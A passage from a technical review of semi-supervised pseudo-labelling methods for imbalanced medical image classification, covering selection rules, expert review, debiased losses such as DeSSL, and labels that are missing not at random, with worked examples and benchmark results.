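Cheng and colleagues' method, DyTrim, removes images from training instead. At each pass through the data, it shows the network a black image and records the predicted probability of each class. It then leaves that proportion of the class's labelled images out of the pass, starting with those that have the lowest loss. If the network predicts 80% mole, 16% melanoma and 4% dermatofibroma for the black image, and the labelled set has 70, 20 and 10 images of these classes, DyTrim would train on about 14 moles, 17 melanomas and 10 dermatofibromas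 in that pass.

The remaining labelled images are the difficult ones, and in medicine some are difficult because the expert label is wrong. If three of 70 mole images were mislabelled, they would probably have high losses and be among the 14 that remain. Cheng and colleagues tested only on everyday photographs, where label errors are less of a concern.

DyTrim's formula randomly skips some of the unlabelled images that pass the threshold and have a below-average utility score. The paper's introduction describes the opposite, the removal of uncertain and inconsistent images. On CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 ratio, DyTrim reached 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for CDMAD. Adding DyTrim to CCL, a stronger method, improved results by 0 to 0.6 points on the CIFAR datasets.

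### Informative images and class prototypes

Two methods designed for medical images question whether confidence should decide at all. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *ACPL*, argue that the most confident images teach a model least and mostly belong to majority classes. Their method, presented at a 2022 conference, chooses images that differ from the labelled ones. It works as follows:

1. The network trains on the labelled images alone. These also form the initial "anchor set".
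2. For each unlabelled image, the program finds the $K$ most similar anchors and averages their similarity to it. The result, $d$, is low for images unlike anything in the anchor set.
3. The program fits three overlapping normal distributions to these scores and selects the images that most probably belong to the group with the lowest similarity, called "high information". It applies no confidence threshold.
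4. Each selected image gets a blended pseudo-label, $d \times$ the network's prediction $+\,(1-d)\times$ the average label of its $K$ nearest anchors.
5. Of the newly labelled images, those with the fewest connections to other unlabelled images join the anchor set. The network then trains on all labelled and pseudo-labelled images, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose $d$ is 0.7, the network gives a lesion a 30% probability of melanoma, and 60% of its nearest anchors are melanomas. The pseudo-label is then $0.7 \times 0.30 + 0.3 \times 0.60$, or 39% melanoma. Using the neighbours limits confirmation bias, because their labels don't come directly from the current network. But Liu and colleagues say that neighbours are less reliable than the network for unusual images, and the formula gives neighbours more influence as images become more unusual.

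They tested the selection rule on ChestX-ray14, a set of 112,120 chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, using labels for 2% of the training images. A baseline trained only on the labelled images had an AUC of 65.8%. Pseudo-labelling raised the AUC to 67.8% with low-information images, 71.2% with medium-information images and 74.4% with high-information images. About 30% of the high-information images had no finding, half the share in the full collection, while the share with four rare findings rose from between 5% and 10% to almost 30%.

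This is good evidence that a rule without class labels can find more of the rare cases, but not every finding benefited. With 20% of the labels, average AUC rose from 78.2% to 81.8% and pneumonia gained more than four points, but hernia, the rarest finding, stayed at about 86%. The advantage over the best competing method was modest, between 0.1 and 0.8 points.

On ISIC 2018, a skin lesion benchmark with the same 10,015 images as HAM10000, Liu and colleagues used labels for 20% of the training set:

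| Method | AUC | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled only | 90.2% | 65.5% | 52.0% |
| Ordinary self-training | 90.6% | 67.6% | 54.5% |
| SRC-MT, the best earlier method | 93.6% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| ACPL | 94.4% | 72.1% | 62.2% |

An image can differ from the labelled set for reasons other than a rare diagnosis, such as a different camera, a ruler in the frame, or a disease that none of the labels covers. Liu and colleagues assume that no such diseases are present. The rule also misses rare cases that look ordinary. An early melanoma that closely resembles a mole lies near the mole anchors, so ACPL would classify it as uninformative.

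*SPLAL* (Mahmood, Raj and colleagues, 2023) takes a more conservative approach. It keeps a prototype of each class, a typical set of features calculated from recently used training images. It compares each unlabelled image with all the prototypes and selects the image if its similarities to them meet a reliability criterion. It then labels the selected images by a weighted vote of three classifiers: one based on the prototypes, one based on the nearest neighbours, and the network's usual final layer.

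Prototypes are attractive for imbalanced data because a class has one prototype whether it has 15 images or 1,500, so the class prior does not affect the comparison. In the two-class example, however, labelling every image by the nearer prototype alone would find 841 of the 1,000 diseased images but also label 1,428 healthy ones as diseased, a precision of 37%. The selection criterion and the other two classifiers have to reject most of these false positives. A prototype based on few labelled images can also be off-centre, and once pseudo-labelled images contribute to it, errors in their labels can move it further from the centre.

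SPLAL also has an "alignment loss", which is unrelated to distribution alignment. It penalises differences between the predictions for a lightly and a strongly altered copy of the same image. Mahmood and colleagues credit it with reducing bias towards majority classes, but it doesn't take class sizes into account and would be zero for a network that classified every lesion as a mole.

On ISIC 2018, they report relative improvements of 2.24% in accuracy and 11.40% in F1 over the best earlier method. An 11.40% relative gain on an F1 score of 62%, such as ACPL's, would be about seven percentage points. If the F1 score weights all classes equally, as is usual for this benchmark, the larger gain in F1 suggests that the rarer lesions benefited most.

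### Correction by pathologists

All these rules rely on what the model has already learned. A pathologist who looks at the image can add new information. Alkhan and colleagues' (2026) study of perineural invasion is one of the few to measure the effect of pseudo-labels with and without such a review. In perineural invasion, tumour cells enter the sheath around a nerve or lie against at least a third of its circumference. The affected areas are a tiny part of the slide, and experts disagree in up to 26% of difficult cases.

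A "teacher" model learned from 150 slides with detailed annotations, 50 each from the colon, prostate and pancreas. It then pseudo-labelled small patches of 90 further slides, using the 0.9 threshold. A reviewer checked the patches with a high predicted probability of invasion, removed false positives, confirmed the correct ones, and added examples of the misleading benign tissue to the benign class. A new model then trained on all the data, including 112 pancreatic slides with rougher annotations that the teacher hadn't used.

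Alkhan and colleagues chose plain pseudo-labelling over FixMatch because it produces definite labels that a pathologist can inspect and correct, whereas FixMatch replaces its labels at every training step.

With the Virchow-2 encoder, the baseline produced 5.64 false positives per slide. Unreviewed pseudo-labels reduced this to 3.80 and the review to 2.51. The review accounted for 30% of the improvement in F1 but 41% of the reduction in false positives, as one would expect from a step that mostly removes false alarms. The effect of the whole procedure differed greatly between organs:

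| Organ | F1, before and after | False positives per slide, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 0.597 → 0.781 | 10.4 → 1.87 |
| Colon | 0.760 → 0.817 | 2.73 → 1.93 |
| Prostate | 0.866 → 0.875 | 3.7 → 3.7 |

Alkhan and colleagues attribute the improved results for the pancreas to the added examples of benign, scar-like tissue. That is plausible, but the results for each organ compare the baseline with the final model, so they don't separate the effect of the review from that of the extra pseudo-labels.

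With the UNI encoder, false positives fell from 2.93 to 0.40 per slide in the pancreas but rose from 2.22 to 3.42 overall. If the overall and pancreas figures use the same threshold, false positives must have more than doubled in the other two organs. A review that fixes one encoder's errors may therefore do little to reduce another's.

The paper states that the teacher trained on the 150 annotated slides, which include the 45 test slides. If the teacher did train on the test slides, its pseudo-labels could have passed on information about them and inflated the results.

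### The images that experts never see

The reviewer in that study saw only patches that the model had flagged as likely invasion. This finds false positives efficiently, but the reviewer never saw invasion that the model had missed. The Virchow-2 results reflect this, with precision rising from 68% to 83% over the whole procedure and recall rising only from 81% to 84%.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *BoostMIS*, send experts a different set of images. They collected scans of patients in whom cancer had spread to the spine and might be pressing on the spinal cord. BoostMIS first trains much like FixMatch, with an adaptive threshold for the class with fewer images:

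$$\epsilon_t = \alpha \cdot \min\left\{1, \frac{\text{Count}_t}{\text{Count}_{t-1}}\right\} + \frac{\beta N_A}{2K}$$

$\text{Count}_t$ is the number of unlabelled images with confidence above $\alpha + \beta$, and $N_A$ is the number of images chosen for annotation, at most $2K$. With $\alpha = 0.80$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the threshold is 0.95 when the count is steady and $N_A$ is at its maximum. If the count drops by a tenth, the threshold falls to 0.87, so more images pass. After a set number of steps, the threshold stays at $\alpha + \beta$.

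Experts label images selected by two rules from those that fail the threshold. The first selects the $K$ most unstable images, meaning those whose predictions change most when their features are shifted slightly in the direction that affects the prediction most. The second selects $K$ images with very uncertain predictions, drawn evenly from each predicted class, and favours images typical of the collection over outliers. The newly labelled images join the training set, and the cycle repeats. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report that BoostMIS clearly outperformed existing semi-supervised methods on their scans. Since the expert labels add information, the fairest comparison is with a method that receives the same number of new labels for randomly chosen images.

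The two-class example shows how much the choice of images matters. If an expert reviews 100 images, the expected number of diseased ones among them is:

| Images shown to the expert | Diseased images per 100 |
|---|---|
| Random sample of the archive | 10 |
| Accepted as diseased | 97 |
| Disease probability close to 50% | about 50 |
| Accepted as healthy | 1.3 |

Uncertain images are the most useful to review because they contain five times as many diseased cases as a random sample, and the model can't yet identify them. Reviewing images that the model has accepted as diseased would mostly confirm correct labels here. That kind of review was more useful for perineural invasion because the model was overconfident about benign look-alikes.

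Neither BoostMIS nor the perineural study shows experts the images in the bottom row, which include the 85 diseased cases that enter training labeled healthy. An expert would have to review about 79 of these images on average to find one such case, or about 20 if they started with the accepted images closest to the threshold. These are also the errors that reinforce themselves, as in the earlier rounds of the example.

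The rules that favour rare classes fail in the opposite direction, because they also amplify false rare labels. CReST and TaMatch give more influence to any image labelled as a rare class, including a harmless lesion that the model mistakes for a dermatofibroma. An expert can catch such errors with little effort because rare labels are few. In the two-class example, checking all 622 disease predictions would remove 161 wrong ones.

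Expert reviewers also make errors, and how often they do probably depends on how the images reach them. Alkhan and colleagues cite a colorectal cancer study in which routine pathology reports mentioned perineural invasion in as few as 16% of cases, while specialists who re-examined the slides found it in 22%.

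## Correcting the training loss with labelled images

A program can estimate how much pseudo-labels distort the training loss by using the labelled training images, which experts have already reviewed. It computes the pseudo-label loss on these images too, as if their labels were unknown, and subtracts the result from the total. Schmutz and colleagues presented this method at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023 as debiased semi-supervised learning, or DeSSL. It needs no extra labels or target class distribution, but it assumes that the labelled images are a random sample of the archive.

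### Why more data doesn't remove the bias

Training should minimise the risk $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$, which is the average loss that a model with weights $\theta$ would have over the whole population if every image had its true label. Most semi-supervised methods minimise something else:

$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{SSL}}(\theta) = \overline{L}_{\mathcal{L}} + \lambda\,\overline{H}_{\mathcal{U}}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on a true label, $H$ is the loss on a pseudo-label, and $\lambda$ is a weight. A bar means an average over either the labelled images ($\mathcal{L}$) or the unlabelled ones ($\mathcal{U}$). The first term has expected value $\mathcal{R}(\theta)$, so the sum has expected value $\mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[H]$. The extra term doesn't shrink as the hospital collects more images.

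Suppose that 40% of the images with a certain appearance show a disease. The labelled loss on these images is lowest when the model gives them a disease probability $q$ of 40%. If the program pseudo-labels every image with its more probable class, they all become "healthy". With $\lambda = 1$, the average loss on them is

$$-0.4\ln q - 0.6\ln(1-q) - \ln(1-q)$$

which is lowest at $q = 20\%$. With more data, the model only settles more exactly on this wrong answer. A confidence threshold of 0.95 limits the distortion to images about which the model is already sure. For example, a disease probability of 4% would become 2%.

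Many training methods add a term to the loss, such as a penalty on large weights. Schmutz and colleagues point out that such penalties usually lose their influence as the dataset grows and favour smooth changes in the predictions. The pseudo-label term, by contrast, usually keeps its influence and favours sharp boundaries.

### Subtracting the same term

DeSSL adds a third term, the pseudo-label loss on the labelled images, with a minus sign:

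$$\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{DeSSL}}(\theta) = \overline{L}_{\mathcal{L}} + \lambda\,\overline{H}_{\mathcal{U}} - \lambda\,\overline{H}_{\mathcal{L}}$$

Its expected value is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{DeSSL}}(\theta)\big] &= \mathbb{E}[L] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{U}}[H] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{L}}[H] \\ &= \mathcal{R}(\theta)\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds only if labels are missing completely at random, which means that neither an image's appearance nor its class affects whether it has a label. Labelled and unlabelled images then follow the same distribution, and the two averages of $H$ cancel. The cancellation holds for any $\lambda$ and any fixed weights, however bad the pseudo-labels are. In the example above, the subtraction removes the last $\ln(1-q)$, and the best prediction is 40% again.

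In plain pseudo-labelling with $\lambda = 1$, a labelled image of a mole adds nothing to the loss if the model gives it a 97% probability of being a mole, because $L$ and $H$ are identical. If the model gives a melanoma a 97% probability of being a mole and a 2% probability of being a melanoma, $L$ is 3.91 and $H$ is 0.03, so almost the whole loss remains. Training therefore stops pushing correct predictions towards 100% and concentrates on labelled images that the model gets wrong.

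One weakness of this correction is that once a large network has fitted its few labelled images almost perfectly, the subtraction cancels the labelled loss, and training relies only on the pseudo-label loss on unlabelled images. The two-line proof doesn't rule this out because it treats the weights as fixed, whereas trained weights depend on the labelled images. Schmutz and colleagues also prove that the trained model approaches the best available one as the dataset grows, but a dataset with fifteen labelled images of a rare class is far from that limit.

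### When the correction makes the estimate more precise

An unbiased estimate of the risk can still be too noisy to be useful. Schmutz and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the variance of the corrected estimate is lowest at

$$\lambda_{\text{opt}} = \frac{n_u}{n}\,\frac{\text{Cov}(L, H)}{\text{Var}(H)}$$

where it equals

$$\text{Var}\big(\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{DeSSL}}\big) = \Big(1 - \frac{n_u}{n}\,\rho^2\Big)\,\text{Var}\big(\hat{\mathcal{R}}_{\text{labelled only}}\big)$$

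Here $n_u$ is the number of unlabelled images, $n$ is the total number of images, and $\rho$ is the correlation between $L$ and $H$. The unlabelled images help only if images with a high pseudo-label loss also tend to have a high true loss. If 90% of the images are unlabelled and $\rho$ is 0.5, the variance falls by 22.5%, as much as it would with 29% more labelled images. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the variance falls by less than 4%. Overconfidence weakens the correlation, because a melanoma that the model confidently calls a mole has a high $L$ and a low $H$.

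Zhu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Self-Training*, propose a nearly identical loss and illustrate it with the simpler task of estimating an average. The same calculation works for the disease prevalence in the two-class example, which has 1,000 diseased images among 10,000 unlabelled ones. Suppose there are also 100 labelled images, drawn at random, and an independently trained classifier that labels 622 of the unlabelled images as diseased. The estimates are:

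| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 10% | 3.0 points |
| True labels and pseudo-labels pooled | 6.3% | 0.2 points |
| Corrected, $\lambda = 1$ | 10% | 2.6 points |
| Corrected, best $\lambda$ (0.68) | 10% | 2.5 points |

Pooling the labelled and pseudo-labelled images gives a precise but biased estimate of the training loss. The corrected estimate is right on average, but it is only slightly more precise than an estimate from the labelled images alone, because the classifier misses more than half of the diseased images.

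The formula for the best $\lambda$ is hard to use in practice. Schmutz and colleagues got unstable results when they estimated the best $\lambda$ from a few labels. When they used the labels of the CIFAR-10 test set instead, they got 0.66 for FixMatch and about 31 for plain pseudo-labelling. Any $\lambda$ between zero and twice the best value reduces the variance, so the usual choice of 1 reduces it for both methods.

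### Results on skin lesions and four other medical datasets

The main medical experiment used DermaMNIST with 1,000 labelled images and five random splits. Balanced accuracy was 26.9% (±2.3) with labelled images only, 22.0% (±1.5) with plain pseudo-labelling and 28.8% (±1.0) with the correction, with 95% confidence intervals in percentage points. The correction clearly undid the harm from the pseudo-labels, but its advantage over using labelled images only is uncertain.

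All three figures are low, since guessing at random among seven classes gives 14.3%. If each model recognised 95% of the moles, it would still misdiagnose most of the rarer lesions. Average recall for the other six lesion types would be about 16% with labelled images only, 10% with pseudo-labels and 18% with the correction.

Plain accuracy hides these differences. Schmutz and colleagues measured it on the five smallest two-dimensional MedMNIST datasets, using a small five-layer network and $\lambda = 1$:

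| Dataset | Labelled images | Labelled only | Pseudo-labels | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermaMNIST (skin lesions) | 1,000 | 69.0% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| PneumoniaMNIST (chest X-rays) | 585 | 83.9% | 85.8% | 84.4% |
| RetinaMNIST (retinal photographs) | 160 | 48.3% | 47.8% | 49.4% |
| BreastMNIST (breast ultrasound) | 78 | 76.2% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| BloodMNIST (blood cells) | 1,700 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 83.7% |

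The correction had the highest accuracy on three of the five datasets, but it beat the labelled-only baseline on these by only 0.3 to 1.1 points, less than the reported uncertainty. Accuracy can also mislead when classes are imbalanced, since a model that labelled every skin lesion a mole would be right about 67% of the time. The correction's AUC was slightly lower than the baseline's on four of the five datasets.

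The evidence on calibration is more favourable to the correction. Pseudo-labelling raised the test cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors heavily, on all five datasets. On DermaMNIST it rose from the baseline's 1.95 to 2.51. Schmutz and colleagues report that the corrected version had a lower cross-entropy than standard pseudo-labelling on every dataset. However, a model that gave all seven lesion types in DermaMNIST the same probability would also have a cross-entropy of 1.95, so even the baseline was badly overconfident.

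Cross-entropy also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. On CIFAR-10, Schmutz and colleagues directly measured the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, and the correction reduced it. With a large $\lambda$, the corrected model also had a smaller gap than the baseline trained only on labelled images, while the uncorrected model never did.

### FixMatch with the correction

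At first, training FixMatch with the correction was unstable and produced models much worse than the labelled-only baseline. FixMatch computes its labelled loss on lightly altered images and its pseudo-label loss on strongly altered ones, and Schmutz and colleagues suspect that these two losses were too weakly correlated. The formula itself may be a more direct cause, because subtracting the pseudo-label loss lowers the total loss whenever the network fails to recognise a strongly altered labelled image, and nothing in the original labelled loss counteracts this.

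They solved the problem by averaging the labelled loss over a lightly and a strongly altered copy, and setting $\lambda$ to ½. If the pseudo-label of a labelled image is correct, the subtracted term now cancels the loss on the strongly altered copy. They called this version DeFixMatch and tested it on photographs:

| Measure | Labelled only | Modified FixMatch, uncorrected | DeFixMatch | Original FixMatch |
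|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy, 4,000 labels | 87.3% | 93.9% | 95.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 worst class | 70.1% | 82.3% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-100 accuracy, 10,000 labels | 62.6% | 69.3% | 71.2% | 71.9% |
| CIFAR-100 worst class | 28% | 23% | 31% | 29% |

The correction improved the modified method and spread its gains more evenly. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the standard deviation of the benefit ratio across classes fell from 0.12 to 0.06. But the original FixMatch, which has no correction, did about as well as DeFixMatch. Most of the measured gain therefore made up for a drop in performance caused by changing the labelled loss. CIFAR-10 classes are also fairly well separated, and Schmutz and colleagues expect the correction to help more where the cluster assumption fails.

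### A fixed labelling model and a method without pseudo-labels

Using a separate model to assign the pseudo-labels can avoid the problem of memorised labels. Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, use a fixed "teacher" trained on other labelled images. They also adjust $\lambda$ at every training step to keep the updates small and steady, so they don't need to estimate the best value in advance. If the teacher is unreliable, $\lambda$ should fall, giving the labelled images more weight.

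The correction was tested with teachers that were deliberately poor on one group. To estimate age from photographs of faces, a teacher learned from about 800 people over 30 and, in the most extreme case, only 10 younger people. The shortage of younger faces closely parallels a rare disease with few examples in the teacher's training data. A new network then trained on about 700 labelled and 16,500 pseudo-labelled faces. Ordinary pseudo-labelling did worse than training on the labelled faces alone, while the corrected version did better. However, the labelled-only baseline didn't receive the images that had trained the teacher, so the comparison favours the methods that used the teacher.

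Hirose, Irobe and Kanamori (2026), in *Generalized Distribution-Free Semi-Supervised Learning with Risk Rewrite*, obtain an unbiased loss without any pseudo-labels. For two classes, the idea is to treat the archive as a known mixture. Let $\ell$ be the loss from labelling an image "healthy", and let $\pi_D$ and $\pi_H$ be the shares of diseased and healthy images. Then

$$\pi_H\,\mathbb{E}_H[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{U}}[\ell] - \pi_D\,\mathbb{E}_D[\ell]$$

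The program can estimate the right-hand side from unlabelled images and labelled diseased ones, so it gets a second estimate of the loss on healthy images. Hirose and colleagues extend this to many classes and combine the estimates to reduce the variance.

By memorising the labelled diseased images, a deep network can make the subtracted loss so large that the estimated loss for healthy images falls below zero. A real loss cannot be negative, so Hirose and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero. On a table of credit records with 30 labels per class, their method was 78.9% accurate, compared with 78.6% for the labelled-only baseline and 66.3% for pseudo-labelling. On photographs of cats and dogs with the same number of labels, all three were between 55% and 56% accurate. The method also requires the class shares, which Hirose and colleagues treat as known in their experiments.

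### Skewed pseudo-labels under an unbiased loss

DeSSL removes a statistical bias, the difference between the expected training loss and the true risk. The pseudo-labels can remain skewed after this correction. In the two-class example, the perfectly calibrated classifier already minimises the true risk, so an ideal correction would keep it at that minimum and prevent the drift in later rounds. But with a threshold of 0.95, the program would still reject or mislabel 94% of the diseased images.

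The true risk also gives every image the same weight, so common classes dominate it. This may be one reason for the low balanced accuracy on DermaMNIST. The proof would still hold if the labelled loss gave rare classes more weight, but the DermaMNIST experiment did not test such a loss.

For a rare class, the correction depends on very few images. A random sample of 1,000 skin lesions from HAM10000 contains 11 or 12 dermatofibromas on average. If the model happens to classify those correctly, the subtraction contains almost no information about the dermatofibromas the model misses in the archive.

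### Which images doctors label

Benchmarks satisfy the random-labelling assumption because researchers hide labels at random, but clinical datasets rarely satisfy it. Doctors biopsy suspicious lesions and leave harmless-looking ones alone, so pathology labels over-represent disease. Sportisse, Schmutz and colleagues (2023), in *Are labels informative in semi-supervised learning?*, add that doctors may label sick patients first or leave ambiguous cases unlabelled.

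If doctors preferred to label diseased cases, 30 of the 100 labelled images might show disease while the true prevalence is still 10%. The labelled images alone would then give a prevalence estimate of 30%, and pooling them with the pseudo-labels would give 6.5%. The corrected estimate would be 21%, much further from the true prevalence than the pooled estimate. This happens because the classifier misses many diseased images, and the correction assumes that such images are as common in the archive as in the labelled set.

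Choosing images for labelling by difficulty causes a different error. Suppose again that 40% of a group of images that look the same show disease, with $\lambda = 1$ and no threshold. If these images are twice as common among labelled images as among unlabelled ones, the corrected loss is lowest at a disease probability of 50%. If they are half as common, it is lowest at 20%. Training on labelled images alone would still give 40% in both cases, because choosing images by appearance doesn't change the share of the group that is diseased, so here adding unlabelled images makes the prediction worse even with the correction.

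Sportisse and colleagues tested DeFixMatch on a version of CIFAR-10 in which half of the images in one class had labels but only 1% of those in another. It was less accurate than ordinary FixMatch (89.7% compared with 90.9%) and had a higher test loss. A version that estimates how likely each class is to have a label reached 91.9% accuracy.

They also developed a statistical test of whether an image's chance of being labelled depends on its class. On DermaMNIST, when the labelled images were chosen at random, the average p-value was 0.68, which gives no evidence against random labelling. When a simulated doctor had chosen 70 images of each class, the test rejected random labelling in all ten runs. The test assumes that selection depends only on class, so it isn't designed to detect whether doctors choose difficult images within a class.

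Non-random labelling can even be useful if a model accounts for it. Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2025), in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning*, argue that if experts tend to leave ambiguous images unlabelled, the pattern of missing labels shows where the classes overlap. In some cases, mainly when labels are few and the classes overlap moderately, a classifier that uses this pattern can have a lower expected error than one trained on a fully labelled sample. Wang, Wu and McLachlan (2026), in *Learning from Uncertainty-dependent Missing Labels for Semi-supervised Classification*, develop the theory for labels whose absence depends on how uncertain the diagnosis is. To benefit, a hospital would need a realistic model of how its doctors choose which images to label.

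## Unlabelled images with different prevalence or unknown diseases

Doctors' choice of which images to label determines how the labelled set differs from the rest of the archive. A disease may be far more common among the labelled images, or the archive may contain diseases with no labelled images. TMED-2, the Tufts heart ultrasound collection, has both problems. Huang, Sidhom and colleagues (2022) explain in *Fix-A-Step* that the labelled set deliberately over-represents aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. About half of the labelled patients have the severe form, compared with less than 10% of the general population.

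### A balanced labelled set and a mostly healthy archive

Suppose a hospital labels 50 healthy and 50 diseased images, then aligns its pseudo-labels to the same 50:50 split. If its unlabelled archive has 10,000 images and only 500 show the disease, matching that split requires 5,000 disease labels. Even if all 500 diseased images are labelled correctly, the other 4,500 disease labels are false, so their precision can't exceed 10%.

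A confidence threshold rejects many of these labels. The damage score from the earlier two-class example gives an idea of how many remain. A classifier calibrated on the balanced labels gives the archive an average disease probability of 25%, so aligning to 50% multiplies the odds of disease by about three. With a threshold of 0.95, the expected results are:

| Target (healthy:diseased) | Correct disease labels | False disease labels | Precision | Diseased images labelled healthy |
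|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 159 | 64 | 71% | 3 |
| 50:50, from the labelled set | 264 | 255 | 51% | 1 |
| 95:5, the true shares | 40 | 3 | 93% | 31 |

The classifier already overpredicts disease because half of its training images were diseased. Aligning its pseudo-labels to the class shares in the labelled set quadruples the number of false disease labels. Aligning them to the true shares in the unlabelled set removes nearly all of these false labels but brings back the usual skew against disease, and only 40 of the 500 diseased images are labelled correctly.

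### Labels that are missing by class

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2022) assume in *On Non-Random Missing Labels in Semi-Supervised Learning* that an image's chance of having a label depends only on its class. Under this assumption, labelled and unlabelled melanomas look alike and differ only in number, so the classifier can still learn what a melanoma looks like from the labelled ones. Only its estimate of how common each class is needs correcting.

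Their method has three parts. The first changes training on the labelled images, so that the model maximises

$$\log P(y \mid x) - \log \hat P(y)$$

where $\hat P(y)$ is a running average of the predicted probability of class $y$. Hu and colleagues present this as a form of inverse propensity weighting, which counts each labelled image in inverse proportion to its chance of having a label. However, the "propensity" in their formula is never between 0 and 1, so it can't be a real probability. The second part sets a threshold for each class in much the same way as FreeMatch, by multiplying a fixed value by $\big(\hat P(c)/\max_k \hat P(k)\big)^{\beta}$.

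The third combines the weighted labels and the pseudo-labels in a "doubly robust" estimate, which is unbiased if either the weights or the pseudo-labels are correct. In the previous section's example, doctors preferred to label diseased cases, and the corrected prevalence estimate was 21% instead of 10%. If each labelled diseased image counted for 33 archive images and each healthy one for 129, the estimate would be 10%. But calculating those weights requires the number of diseased images in the archive, which the hospital doesn't know. Hu and colleagues use the model's own predictions instead.

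They tested the method on everyday photographs. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, the classes were the same size, but the roughly 140 labels ranged from 50 for one class to one for another. FixMatch reached 65.6% accuracy. DARP raised this to 70.4%, while CReST lowered it to 55.4% and a logit-adjusted loss on the labelled images lowered it to 60.2%. The full method reached 93.8%. The first part alone reached 89.5% and the thresholds alone 88.2%, so either one provided most of the gain over FixMatch.

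These large gains come from a favourable case, because the classes with few labels were common in the archive. In the 95:5 archive, the rule would lower the threshold for disease labels when it should raise it. The average disease probability there is 25%, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the threshold would fall to 0.55. At that threshold, the classifier above would give 407 correct disease labels and 1,281 false ones. Like FreeMatch, the rule lowers the threshold for a rare class as if the classifier were underpredicting it, though the change to the training loss might offset some of the harm.

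A later paper, *Improving realistic semi-supervised learning with doubly robust estimation* (2025), applies the same principle to the archive's class shares. It reports better results on three photograph benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, an inaccurate estimate of the shares did not reduce accuracy.

### Controllable Pseudo-label Generation

A program can also avoid estimating the archive's class shares. In October 2025, Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It on a Leash*, proposed moving reliable pseudo-labelled images into the labelled set and correcting for the class shares of that growing set, which the program can simply count. Their method, Controllable Pseudo-label Generation, works as follows:

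1. For the first 30 passes through the data, the main classifier trains only on the expert-labelled images. An auxiliary classifier trains on all images throughout, much as in FixMatch, to make use of those that the main classifier leaves out.
2. The model then predicts a class for a lightly and a strongly altered copy of each unlabelled image. It accepts a pseudo-label only if both copies get the same class and both probabilities exceed the threshold.
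3. If an image gets different labels at different training steps, a vote decides between them.
4. The accepted images join the labelled set, and the program recalculates each class's share, $\pi_c$.
5. For rare classes, the program creates ten artificial sets of features per image by adding random noise to the real features.
6. The main classifier trains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats from the second step.

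The loss in the last step has the same form as DebiasPL's, with the full adjustment ($\lambda = 1$) and the counted shares $\pi_c$ instead of average predictions. Because the loss accounts for how common each class is, the network's logits should not favour any class.

If we ignore the requirement that both copies agree, the first round in the 95:5 archive would accept 3,028 healthy labels and 223 disease labels, 64 of them wrong. After adding the 100 expert labels, 8.1% of the images in the enlarged set would be labelled as diseased, but only 6.3% would show the disease. The accuracy of the class shares therefore depends on the accuracy of the pseudo-labels. Still, the classifier wouldn't learn the enlarged set's 92:8 ratio as its prior, so the drift seen in the earlier examples would largely stop.

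Hou and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 with a 100:1 class ratio in both the labelled and the unlabelled set. The accuracies were:

| Method | Same classes common in both sets | Order reversed in the unlabelled set | Arbitrary unlabelled shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 68.4% | 57.6% | 62.2% |
| CDMAD | 64.6% | 60.2% | 63.4% |
| Best earlier method in each column | 73.2% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
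| Controllable Pseudo-label Generation | 76.9% | 82.4% | 82.1% |
| True labels for all images | 85.9% | 86.8% | 87.0% |

The advantage is greatest when the two sets differ, as intended. With arbitrary shares, the cycle of accepting and recounting labels raised accuracy from 66.0% to 80.4% in a separate test, and the artificial features added about two more points. On benchmarks with about 100 classes, the gains over the best earlier method were smaller, at two to three points. CDMAD did worse than FixMatch in the first column but clearly better in Lee and Kim's own experiments, so these rankings depend heavily on the set-up.

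Hou and colleagues also prove a bound on the error, but it is useful only if the sum of the pseudo-label error rates over all training steps stays below some limit. Even a small constant error rate would eventually add up to more than that limit. They mention medical diagnosis as a motivation but tested only on photographs and images of house numbers.

### Images that belong to no labelled class

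All of these methods assume that every image in the archive belongs to one of the labelled classes. This is false for TMED-2, whose labels cover only four of the nine or more views common in routine scans. If there were nine equally common views, about 196,000 of the 353,500 unlabelled images would show a view that has no correct pseudo-label. The classifier's four probabilities always add up to 1, so an unfamiliar view that resembles a labelled one can easily pass the threshold. The problem also affects diagnosis. Only some views show the aortic valve, as *A New Semi-supervised Learning Benchmark for Classifying View and Diagnosing Aortic Stenosis* (2021) points out, and the other images can't show whether it has narrowed.

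Removing the unknown images before training may not be enough, even with a perfect filter. In a test with CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues labelled six kinds of animal and drew the unlabelled images from four classes, some of them vehicles. Removing every vehicle gave disappointing results. One explanation they suggest is imbalance among the known classes that remain. When two of the four unlabelled classes were vehicles, the filtered set contained only two of the six animals, so filtering removed the unknown classes but left the known ones with extremely unequal prevalence.

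Their own method, Fix-A-Step, keeps every image. It first blends labelled images with other images, including unlabelled ones, as MixMatch does. At each step it then compares how the labelled and unlabelled losses would change the network, and ignores the unlabelled loss if the changes conflict. When none of the unlabelled images showed an animal, Fix-A-Step raised FixMatch's accuracy from 78.5% to 82.7%, mostly because of the blending. On TMED-2, it helped three semi-supervised methods clearly outperform the labelled-only baseline, and the gains carried over to scans from 17 hospitals in Britain and one in France.

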